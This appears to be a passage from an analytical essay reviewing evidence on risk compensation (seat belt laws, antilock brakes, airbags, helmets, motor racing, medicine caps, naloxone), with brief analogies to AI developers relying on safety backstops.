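A seat belt can affect a pedestrian or cyclist only by changing how its wearer drives. If wearing a belt makes drivers more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise as belt use rises.

Researchers also studied driving itself in the Canadian province of Newfoundland when belt use there rose from 16 to 77 per cent, using Nova Scotia as a comparison. Driving in Newfoundland did not become riskier. With so many people newly belted, a strong shift towards riskier driving should have been noticeable. But the comparison covers only two provinces, and researchers who watch how people drive can't tell whether drivers now make trips in bad weather that they would once have put off.

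The American state laws offered a larger test. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Some were primary laws, which let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt. Others were secondary laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else. Cohen and Einav found that a primary law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and a secondary law by about 11.

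Cohen and Einav used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. In a typical year, crashes killed about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them. The main difficulty was that people choose whether to wear a belt and are more likely to do so where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as climate. They then used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws predicted, a technique called instrumental variables. It works if the laws affect deaths only by getting people to wear belts, and if states did not pass them because deaths were rising. Cohen and Einav argued that legislative timetables and politics had decided the timing, and they found no significant evidence that trends in deaths had affected it.

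The table gives the change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 1 per cent, for example from 50 to 50.5 per cent of people.

| Method | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with one another | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Using only changes predicted by the laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (not clearly different from zero) |

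With the best of the three methods, belts clearly save people in cars and have no clear effect on deaths outside them. The result was similar when Cohen and Einav counted only pedestrian deaths outside cars. They also found no significant effect of belt use on the number of accidents in 17 states over six years. With the first method, more people die outside cars where belt use is higher, which seems to support Peltzman. But more people die inside cars there too, which suggests that dangerous roads lead people to wear belts. Cohen and Einav thought this explained why Garbacz and others had come to accept compensation.

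In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019. In the added years, 21 states moved from a secondary law to a primary one. They also used a newer statistical method. The older method can give wrong estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time, because it partly compares states that have just passed a law with states still responding to a law they passed earlier. The newer method compares states that have just passed a law only with states that never passed that law.

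Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 per cent, with no clear change in deaths among people outside cars. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the method used to estimate it. In one analysis, a primary law reduced deaths in cars by about 5 per cent in its first year and by nearly 9 per cent after four years or more. This increase is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that the benefit will fade as drivers adjust.

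"No clear change" is compatible with some compensation. In the main analysis to 2019, the margin of error for primary laws runs from a fall of roughly 20 per cent in deaths outside cars to a rise of roughly 13 per cent, so drivers could have become somewhat more dangerous to pedestrians without the test detecting it. But on the national figures above, a 5 per cent fall in deaths inside cars amounts to 1,750 lives, and deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35 per cent to cancel it. A rise that large is very unlikely, because it is well outside the margin of error.

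### Results that do point to compensation

Cohen and Einav could not explain one of their results. When they related deaths directly to the laws, and measured percentage changes in the death rate, deaths outside cars were about 9 per cent higher under primary laws. The result held for different groups of states and years, and after they controlled for belt use, but disappeared when they measured the change in deaths per mile instead. If belt use had caused the extra deaths, controlling for it should have removed most of the effect, so they suspected some other cause.

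Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern, with a figure of about 10 per cent for the original years and 8 per cent for the data to 2019, when it was no longer statistically significant. Their appendix also includes four versions of the analysis that weight states by population. In three of them, deaths outside cars rose after a state upgraded from a secondary law to a primary one. Two of the three give the same estimate, about 14 per cent, and differ only in how the margin of error was calculated. The third, which uses the newer method and data to 2019, gives about 9 per cent. In another analysis in the appendix, deaths outside cars rose by about 5 per cent after secondary laws, but this was only weakly significant.

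Among the estimates that relate deaths directly to the laws, all the statistically significant results for people outside cars are increases, which makes them harder to dismiss as chance. But they concern different laws in different versions of the analysis, and most versions show no significant effect. Even if reckless belted drivers caused all of the unexplained 9 per cent increase in Cohen and Einav's results, a primary law in every state would mean about 450 more deaths a year outside cars and, by the same analysis, about 2,100 fewer inside them. The extra deaths would offset roughly a fifth of the lives saved in cars.

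The test can also miss compensation that mainly endangers people in cars. A belted driver who goes faster on a motorway, or sets out in a snowstorm, puts few pedestrians at risk. The only sign of this compensation would be that deaths inside cars fell less than engineers expected.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the offset's size. Before the laws, about 30 per cent of people in front seats wore belts, and a primary law would raise this to about 52 per cent. Laboratory studies suggest that a belt prevents 40 to 50 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise occur in crashes. With a figure of 45 per cent, deaths in cars should fall by about 11 per cent if nobody drives differently. The observed fall was 5 to 9 per cent. If riskier driving explained the whole shortfall, the offset would be between about 0.2 and 0.6 of the expected fall.

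The shortfall has other explanations, however. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and since they crash less often, their belts save fewer lives. Belt use among people in serious crashes may also differ from the rate observed at the roadside. Cohen and Einav attributed the gap between their forecast and the government's to such a difference. They expected 1,500 to 3,000 fewer deaths a year if national belt use rose from 68 to 90 per cent, while the government expected 5,536.

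### What crash tests and crash records leave out

The figure of 45 per cent measures how well a belt protects someone in a crash. Maheshri and Winston argue that many researchers wrongly treat such figures as measures of how many lives belts save on the road, and so "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident".

Police crash records show how deadly crashes are, but not how wearing a belt affects the chance of crashing. Suppose that a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, but people who wear one crash 20 per cent more often. The records would suggest that belts cut deaths by 50 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Estimates can also be wrong because careful drivers are more likely both to wear belts and to avoid crashes. Similarly, a log of AI failures may show how much damage each failure did, but not how many failures a backstop prevented or how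 many happened because developers relied on it.

Maheshri and Winston think more elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. One well-known method compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger who were in the same car when it crashed, but it can't show whether the driver would have crashed without the belt. Researchers sometimes try to correct for which people end up in the crash records. To do that, they need a factor that affects whether people crash but not how badly, and almost everything that affects one affects the other.

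Crash tests and simulated driving have a different fault. Nobody can get hurt in them, so people have no reason to trade safety against time as they would on a real road. This also weakens the simulation evidence that Hoyes reported for risk homeostasis. Cameras in ordinary people's cars avoid the artificial setting, but drivers may behave better when they know someone is watching, and the most reckless are unlikely to volunteer.

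The criticism affects an estimate by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Maheshri and Winston say the agency's estimates of seat belt effectiveness rest on crash tests. If they are right, the number of lives the agency credits to belts is closer to the number belts would have saved if people had not changed how they drove.

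Maheshri and Winston go too far when they use the gap between methods to show how serious the bias is. Crash tests and crash records give reductions of roughly 40 to 60 per cent, against 10 per cent or less in studies of state laws. But the larger figures are for one person putting on a belt, while the smaller ones are for a whole state after a law that persuaded perhaps a fifth of people to wear one. A belt that prevents 45 per cent of deaths should, by the calculation above, produce a fall of only about 11 per cent after a primary law. Most of the gap would therefore exist even without compensation. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but say that this can't explain the gap.

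Maheshri and Winston's objection to crash records does not apply to studies of total deaths per mile, because the miles include those driven by people who never crashed. Such studies must still rely on changes in belt use that are unrelated to other influences on deaths. Maheshri and Winston think state laws passed in different years produced such changes, so they accept the estimates by Cohen and Einav and by Anderson and colleagues.

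Peltzman's study also uses total deaths, and they list it alongside these two with an estimated benefit of zero. But the federal rules applied to the whole country, so he had no unregulated states for comparison and had to rely on his projection. Crandall and Graham's estimates, based on changes over time, share this weakness, as do Garbacz's and Robertson's reworkings of Peltzman's model. Robertson also cited research on deaths in crashes, which is open to the objection about crash records. The Newfoundland comparison avoids that objection because the researchers looked at driving whether or not it ended in a crash, but it depends on belt use changing in a single province.

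## Antilock brakes, airbags and helmets: studies of behaviour

Most of the evidence on seat belts comes from counts of deaths, which don't show how people drove. Researchers have studied behaviour more directly for antilock brakes, airbags and bicycle helmets. Taxi drivers in Munich seem to have offset most or all of the safety benefit of antilock brakes through the way they drove. Ordinary American drivers showed no measurable change, and there is little evidence that wearing a helmet makes cyclists reckless.

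### How antilock brakes work

Braking hard in an emergency can lock a car's wheels, meaning they stop turning while the car is still moving. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead whichever way the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes sense that a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal. Kahane and Dang (2009) note in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that the pedal can vibrate and the system can make a noise during this process, so the driver feels the brakes working.

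Antilock brakes did very well on test tracks. NHTSA made 494 straight-line emergency stops with them switched on, and the car never swung round. With them off, it swung round at least slightly in 72 of 88 stops on one slippery surface. Antilock brakes shortened the stopping distance by 5 per cent on dry concrete and 14 per cent on ordinary wet roads. They lengthened it by 28 per cent on gravel, because they keep the wheels from locking, and locked wheels push up a ridge of stones that helps to stop the car.

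In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans (1998) cites a forecast, based on German crash records, that fitting antilock brakes to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. Such forecasts assumed that drivers would not change their speed or their distance from the car in front.

### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Two German researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, studied taxi drivers in Munich to test the prediction from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis that antilock brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. Some of the cabs had antilock brakes and the others were otherwise identical. Drivers were assigned to cabs at random, so the careful ones could not all choose the better brakes. The researchers collected accident records for 1981 to 1983, then studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

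The cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to a summary by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, drivers with antilock brakes went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and braked very hard more often. They also caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

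Equal accident rates suggest an offset of about 1, if the brakes would otherwise have prevented some accidents. The offset for total harm may have been lower. Evans points out that the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. But in an extension of the study, Aschenbrenner and Biehl analysed a year of the company's accidents and found no difference in severity. The cabs with antilock brakes also had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

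For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis in Oslo on their way to the airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, with an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. The taxis with antilock brakes did not go faster, but the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their speed.

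At 80 kilometres an hour, a gap 0.6 seconds shorter brings a car about 13 metres closer to the one in front. If a car with ordinary brakes needs 40 metres to stop from that speed on a wet road, NHTSA's tests suggest that antilock brakes would save it less than 6 metres. If the brakes caused the whole difference in Oslo, the drivers gave up more distance than they gained. That is a big assumption, because nobody assigned these cabs at random. Drivers with antilock brakes also wore seat belts less often and changed lanes less, and the researchers thought differences in the drivers or their cars might explain both.

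Sagberg and colleagues had expected drivers to compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that limits injuries, and the gaps between vehicles were consistent with this. Hoy and Polborn's model doesn't predict this difference, because in it protection against damage always makes people less careful. The difference may also arise because drivers can try out new brakes but can't feel an airbag work until there is a crash.

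### Watching ordinary drivers

A Canadian test-track experiment with 81 people had results consistent with the taxi studies. People who had seen how much control antilock brakes gave them drove faster round a curve, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal harder. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a track study in which drivers went slightly faster on wet surfaces after practising with antilock brakes. They then needed as much distance for an emergency stop as drivers with standard brakes, so the gain in stopping distance was fully offset (an offset of 1).

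NHTSA doubted that people drive this way on real roads. In the Canadian experiment, the people with antilock brakes had also heard an explanation of the benefits, while the comparison group had neither. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, therefore used a laser gun to measure the speed of passing cars at four places in Ohio, without the drivers noticing. They filmed the number plates to look up which cars had antilock brakes. The brakes made no significant difference to speed on wet or dry roads.

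Cars with antilock brakes were nevertheless slightly faster on average at every site. This is only weak evidence, because the differences at four sites would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. Newer cars also went faster and were more likely to have antilock brakes. The laser gun could not show whether drivers followed other cars more closely, the change that Sagberg and colleagues saw in Oslo.

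*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) did measure following distance. The agency lent volunteers cars fitted with recording equipment for two months, with the antilock system working in only one of them, so that each driver could be compared with and without it. The researchers found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. They did find the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so the equipment could detect differences in driving.

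This is good evidence against a large change among ordinary drivers, at least in the short run. But the volunteers knew that the car was recording them, and a month may be too short to learn to rely on a system that seldom activates. Taxi drivers have more chance to discover what the brakes can do because they drive all day, and they have more reason to take advantage of it because they earn more if they finish a trip sooner.

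### More crashes off the road

The early crash figures puzzled people who had seen the track tests. Kahane and Dang describe an analysis of American fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 that compared cars with antilock brakes to earlier versions of the same models. The cars with antilock brakes had 24 per cent fewer fatal crashes involving other vehicles on wet roads, and 27 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, cyclists, animals or trains. But they had 28 per cent more in which the car ran off the road, and the overall difference was close to zero.

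Peltzman reported nearly the opposite, with fewer deaths inside cars and more among pedestrians. If drivers had become more reckless, they should have endangered pedestrians too, unless being able to steer while braking more than made up for the recklessness.

Evans studied rear-end crashes in five states. On wet roads, antilock brakes cut the risk of hitting the vehicle in front by about 32 per cent but raised the risk of being hit from behind by about 30 per cent, probably because a car with better brakes stops sooner than the driver behind can. This increase involves no extra risk-taking, and it should shrink as more cars get antilock brakes. The results on dry roads suggested compensation more strongly. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that, when both vehicles were moving, cars with antilock brakes were about 23 per cent more likely to hit the one in front. Evans and his co-author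 thought drivers with antilock brakes were following more closely or going faster.

The main explanation other than risk compensation for the cars that ran off the road is that drivers misused the brakes. Many had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which can make antilock brakes less effective. Others were frightened by the vibration. In one of the first accidents involving the system, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the pedal shake and lifted his foot. Drivers may also have swerved in panic. A car with locked front wheels doesn't respond to sharp steering, but a car with antilock brakes does, and may leave the road.

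Mazzae and colleagues describe a 1998 telephone survey that supports this explanation. Many drivers didn't know what antilock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them. Drivers who don't know they have a device can hardly compensate for it. But there was some evidence that owners of cars with antilock brakes trusted them more than other people did.

Two economists, Harless and Hoffer, found that almost all the extra crashes off the road between 1993 and 1995 involved drinking drivers. In cars with antilock brakes, drinking drivers had 64 per cent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 per cent fewer. By 1996 to 1998 the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that these drivers were especially bad at using the brakes at first and later learned more about them.

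The timing fits misuse as an explanation, because in 1995 the government, manufacturers and insurers began teaching people to keep their foot down on the brake. But in the same campaign they told drivers not to follow more closely or corner faster because they had antilock brakes. If the campaign worked, it could have reduced compensation as well as misuse, so we can't tell from the fall in crashes which had been to blame.

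Nor did the problem go away completely. Kahane and Dang analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found these changes for passenger cars with antilock brakes:

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% (not clearly different from zero) | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +13% |
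| Hitting another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road, when at fault | −12% | −37% |

Antilock brakes therefore prevent a fair number of crashes but hardly any fatal ones. Compared with the German forecast of 10 to 15 per cent fewer severe crashes, a 1 per cent fall in fatal crashes would mean losing more than nine tenths of the expected benefit. This comparison is rough, and only the benefit lost through riskier driving counts as risk compensation. Kahane and Dang could not explain why cars with antilock brakes still ran off the road more often. They thought some drivers might still not know how to use the brakes, and noted that NHTSA's research had found little sign of more aggressive driving.

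Electronic stability control, a later system that brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide off course, had much better results. In cars that already had antilock brakes, it reduced fatal crashes off the road by an estimated 36 per cent. Vaa (2013) remarked that this contrast might seem a paradox. If better control tempts people to drive faster, stability control should have tempted them too. One difference is that stability control works without any action by the driver, which makes it hard to misuse. Drivers may also notice it less.

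### Airbags and brakes in Washington State

People who buy safety equipment differ from people who don't. In a British survey of about 21,000 drivers by TRL, a transport research organisation, those with antilock brakes reported about 10 per cent fewer accidents a year. But they were more likely to be middle-aged men, and their cars tended to have larger engines and cover more miles, so the brakes may not have been the reason.

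Mannering and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by following individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State about their cars and matched the answers to state accident records for 1992 to 1996. About 270 drivers changed to a car with an airbag during those years, and about as many changed to one with antilock brakes. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of people with and without an accident, then weighted the results to match accidents statewide.

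They estimated the chance of an accident together with the chance that a driver would have each device. Like Cohen and Einav, they used instrumental variables. Theirs were insurance discounts and whether the driver had previously owned another car with the same device. Earlier ownership is a doubtful choice, since a cautious driver might buy antilock brakes every time.

Mannering and colleagues found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or on accidents that caused an evident injury. Cautious drivers also seemed more likely than others to buy both. The researchers concluded that drivers had used the extra protection to travel faster.

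Their figures don't establish that. They estimated that airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by about 20 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 70 per cent to a rise of roughly 30 per cent. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The researchers compared the 20 per cent with an engineering forecast of up to 40 per cent, which would make the offset 0.5, and said that considerable offsetting was clearly occurring. But elsewhere they give 40 per cent as the forecast for deaths and 20 per cent for injuries. Using the injury forecast would make the offset 0. They acknowledge that the data can't rule out partial or complete offsetting, but they can't rule out zero offsetting either. They also had no measurements of how fast or how closely people drove.

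Other evidence on airbags is also mixed. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that insurance claims for injuries tended to rise, relative to other cars, when a model gained an airbag. Looking at the years separately, they found a rise in two periods and no effect in two others. They also found that cars with airbags started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes they studied in Virginia. Harless and Hoffer later questioned the result on insurance claims because the data included hire cars, whose drivers may behave differently from people who own their cars.

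### Do helmets make cyclists take more risks?

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without. For example, they were less likely to have been drinking or to have broken traffic rules.

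The count of 18 to two makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Most of these studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and careful people may wear helmets and also obey traffic lights. One study found that children without helmets were more likely to smoke, drink and skip school, which is little evidence of how wearing a helmet affects cycling. A helmet wearer could ride more safely than other people and still take more risks than he would without one. In an Australian study of cyclists injured in collisions with motor vehicles, those with helmets were less likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed signals, but more likely to have been riding on fast roads.

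Only three of the studies, all Norwegian, measured the same people cycling with and without a helmet. In the earliest, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill in Oslo. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly and felt less safe without it, while those who didn't normally wear one rode at much the same speed either way. A second experiment, with 27 people, had a similar result. In the third, people who rarely wore helmets rode no faster with one than without, even after they had time to get used to it.

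The Norwegian researchers took the first two results as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted them as evidence against it, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that putting one on makes a person speed up. They disagree partly about definitions. Regular wearers who slow down without a helmet are showing risk compensation in reverse, like the father who slowed down when his daughter took off her seat belt. But a helmet law mainly affects people who don't already wear helmets, and in these experiments they did not speed up.

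When a law in New South Wales required cyclists to wear helmets, observers recorded that helmet use among those aged 16 and over rose from 25 to 77 per cent between 1990 and 1991, and the share obeying traffic rules rose slightly. As with seat belts in Newfoundland, the observations should have revealed any large increase in recklessness. A smaller increase could have gone undetected if the law led some of the less careful cyclists to give up cycling.

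One of the two supporting studies was a laboratory experiment in which Gamble and Walker asked people wearing either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap to inflate a balloon on a computer screen, a standard test of risk-taking. Those in helmets took more risks. But a helmet doesn't reduce the risks in a computer game, so they were not responding to a real improvement in their safety. At most, the experiment suggests that wearing something associated with safety can make people bolder without their reasoning about it.

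A French experiment has had more influence than its data justify. Messiah and colleagues studied people in Bordeaux who had borrowed bicycles, some of whom had received a free helmet, a leaflet about helmets or both. Cameras at five places recorded 587 of these cyclists a total of 2,621 times. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 kilometres an hour and men without averaged 16.8, but women showed no such difference. The researchers concluded that men compensate for wearing helmets, though not enough to cancel the protection.

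Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, called this conclusion false. Cyclists were randomly chosen to get a free helmet, but they decided for themselves whether to wear it, and nobody had measured their speeds beforehand. Fast riders may have been more inclined to wear one. The same man might also ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and wear one for a long weekend ride. Only 99 observations were of helmeted riders, and these came from at most 39 people. Men may still have sped up when they wore helmets, but the experiment can't establish whether they did. Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the experiment, 15 of them as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admitted making the same mistake in their own report.

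### Drivers who pass a cyclist in a helmet

The other supporting study looked at drivers rather than cyclists. In 2007 the British psychologist Ian Walker reported measurements, taken from his bicycle, of how much room overtaking vehicles gave him. On average they passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Drivers may have taken less care around him because they thought he was better protected or more skilled. They would then be compensating for someone else's protection, which could happen even if helmets did not change how cyclists ride.

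Olivier and Walter reanalysed the data in 2013. They argued that Walker had recorded so many vehicles that even a very small difference would be statistically significant. When they sorted the vehicles by whether each had left at least a metre of space, the effect of the helmet disappeared. The difference appeared mainly among vehicles that passed more than two metres away.

Sorting distances into two groups loses information, so the reanalysis doesn't show that drivers ignored the helmet. But it makes the finding much less worrying, because a driver who leaves 2.1 metres instead of 2.2 puts the cyclist in hardly any more danger. Walker was also the only rider and knew when he was wearing the helmet, so he may have ridden a little differently without meaning to.

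### Laboratory tests, observed behaviour and crash counts

Laboratory and test-track experiments can show whether protection, or just the feeling of it, makes people bolder. The researcher decides who gets the protection, so cautious people can't sort themselves into one group. But participants, like people in driving simulators, have much less to lose than drivers on a real road.

Observing people in traffic shows which habits change when the danger is real, but not how much safety people lose as a result. To calculate how much of the safety benefit the shorter following gaps in Oslo offset, researchers would have to estimate how many extra crashes those gaps cause. Observers can also miss changes they didn't set out to measure. For example, measuring speed with a speed gun doesn't show how closely drivers follow the car ahead.

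Crash counts measure harm, including harm from changes in behaviour that researchers didn't think to look for. But researchers can't tell from the counts alone whether crashes resulted from compensation, misuse of the device or the poorer brakes of the car behind. Serious crashes are also so rare that even five years of records for 1,307 drivers contained very few. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's Munich study combined crash counts with random assignment and observation of driving, which makes it the strongest evidence here for a large offset, although it covers only taxi drivers and one device.

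## When compensation is large, and how far a company resembles a driver

Taxi drivers in Munich seem to have offset most of the safety benefit of antilock brakes by taking more risks, while ordinary drivers in Ohio drove much as before. James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, proposed four conditions for compensation to explain such differences in a lecture published in 2000. An AI developer seems to meet all four, but it differs from a driver in other ways, above all in that most of the people it endangers are outside the company.

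### Hedlund's four conditions

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the safety measure, which is why nobody compensates for steel beams hidden in a car door. The measure must affect them, chiefly by making them feel safer. They need a motive to take more risk, such as a taxi driver's wish to finish the trip sooner. They must also have control over their behaviour, and drivers have a good deal of it because police don't strictly enforce most traffic laws.

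Hedlund worded these as rules about when compensation won't happen. If any condition is missing, we should expect little compensation. If all four hold, compensation is likely, but the rules give no way to calculate the offset. Sometimes all four hold and people still compensate only a little. For example, anyone can see that another person is wearing a face mask and can choose how close to stand. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer, but the compensation was at best partial.

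The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik proposed a longer list of six factors, which Vrolix also describes. Two of them, noticing the measure and having something to gain, match Hedlund's. Elvik also expected more compensation when the measure makes a large difference to safety, when it prevents accidents instead of making injuries less severe, and when an accident would do little damage to property. His remaining factor is whether people were already taking extra care because of the danger, since only then do they have extra care to give up. For example, drivers who slow down for a narrow road can speed up once it is widened.

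### Racing drivers

Motor racing meets Hedlund's conditions unusually well. Drivers know their safety equipment, can win by going slightly faster or squeezing through a smaller gap, and decide for themselves when to try it. Racing also avoids some of the problems of ordinary crash statistics. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that in NASCAR, the American stock car series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, and races mostly take place in dry weather. The rules also require every driver to use the safety equipment, including seat belts.

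*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used NASCAR records beginning in 1972 to estimate that making the cars 10 per cent safer led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. Suppose each crash is therefore 10 per cent less likely to injure the driver, and crashes rise by 2 per cent. Injuries then fall by 8.2 per cent instead of 10, so the offset is about 0.2. Crashes would have to rise by 11 per cent to cancel the whole benefit. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Sobel said this was good for the sport because fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers would get hurt.

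According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, a later study by Andrew Maness found a somewhat stronger response. He analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found up to 3.8 per cent more recklessness for each 10 per cent improvement in safety. By the same calculation, the offset is at most about 0.34. Over those years NASCAR introduced energy-absorbing walls, a safer car and the HANS device, which stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Maness estimated that together they increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6 per cent.

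Injury records suggest that drivers kept most of the safety benefit. NASCAR made safety a priority after Dale Earnhardt died in a race in 2001. Five years later, ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents had increased but injuries had fallen, and that no one had died in competition in about 3,000 crashes since Earnhardt's death.

Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. According to Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), the study's data cover the introduction of the HANS device. The device doesn't protect mechanics beside the track, so any extra crashes it causes add to their risk. Peltzman predicted the same effect on pedestrians.

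The largest estimate comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (Potter, 2011) found that the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 1. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that a crash would be fatal. This goes against Elvik's expectation that people compensate less for protection against injury, but it fits Hoy and Polborn's model, in which protection that limits damage always reduces care. A racing driver knows what will happen in a crash and can plan accordingly, whereas an ordinary driver may rarely think about an airbag.

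Hedlund's conditions hold in both sports, so they cannot explain why the offset was about 1 in Formula One and perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 in NASCAR. Formula One cars also changed in many other ways over that decade, and Potter's result depends on separating the effects of those changes from the effect of safety. The NASCAR studies show that skilled professionals with a strong motive to take risks may give up only a modest part of their extra protection.

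### Medicine caps and other people's danger

If parents take less care with medicine bottles, their children are the ones who may get hurt. From 1972, American rules required aspirin makers to use caps that small children find hard to open, although each maker could still sell one size without them. W. Kip Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) compared poisonings of children under five before and after the change and found no significant fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps. Poisonings from other painkillers had increased, and Viscusi linked about 3,500 extra cases a year to parents becoming less careful with medicines generally.

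Parents meet most of Hedlund's conditions. They notice the safety cap every time they open the bottle, they may believe it makes the bottle safe, and they decide where to keep it. But their only motive for taking less care is convenience, and they care a great deal about the child. Some of the effect may not be risk compensation, since adults find the caps awkward and may leave them off for that reason, without thinking the child is safer. By the late 1970s, about half the aspirin poisonings involved bottles that someone had left open.

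Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the American agency responsible for the caps, found a much more favourable result for prescription medicines. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), he estimated that the packaging had reduced child deaths by up to 45 per cent from the level otherwise expected, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. He and Viscusi studied different medicines and different outcomes, so both could be right. Both also had to estimate what would have happened without a national rule, a difficulty that weakened Peltzman's study too.

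Viscusi's finding about other painkillers raises the possibility that people who trust a safety measure become careless about dangers it doesn't cover. Most road studies don't test this. An AI developer with a good filter for questions about biological weapons might similarly worry less about unrelated faults, although Viscusi's study provides little evidence that it would.

### Naloxone

The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. Over the past two decades, American states have made it easier for drug users and their friends and families to get. If users believe that someone nearby can revive them, they may take larger doses or stronger drugs.

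Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this in a paper first circulated in 2018. Like the researchers who studied seat belt laws, they relied on states having changed their laws at different times. They found that wider access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and more opioid-related theft, with no overall reduction in deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 per cent. These results are consistent with an offset of about 1 nationally and above 1 in the Midwest.

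Other researchers found that naloxone laws saved lives. Daniel Rees and colleagues studied deaths from 1999 to 2014 and estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11 per cent. Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell (2019) separated the laws by type. They found that deaths fell in states that let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, while weaker laws had no clear effect. The differences between laws may explain part of the disagreement, because a law that gets little naloxone to people gives them little protection and little reason to compensate.

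The increase in emergency visits is also weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears, because someone revived by naloxone may go to hospital when they might otherwise have died at home. Survivors can also overdose again. Doleac and Mukherjee recognised that survival could increase drug use even if nobody became more reckless. Their critics, including Richard Frank, Keith Humphreys and Harold Pollack, argued that the spread of fentanyl, a very powerful opioid, could account for the rise in Midwestern deaths.

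Hedlund's conditions give no clear prediction here either. Users have a very strong motive to take drugs, but addiction limits their control over how much they take, and they often don't know how potent a drug is. They also can't give themselves naloxone once they are unconscious. A backstop that depends on somebody else responding quickly is less reassuring than a seat belt, at least to people who have thought about it.

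### Applying the conditions to an AI developer

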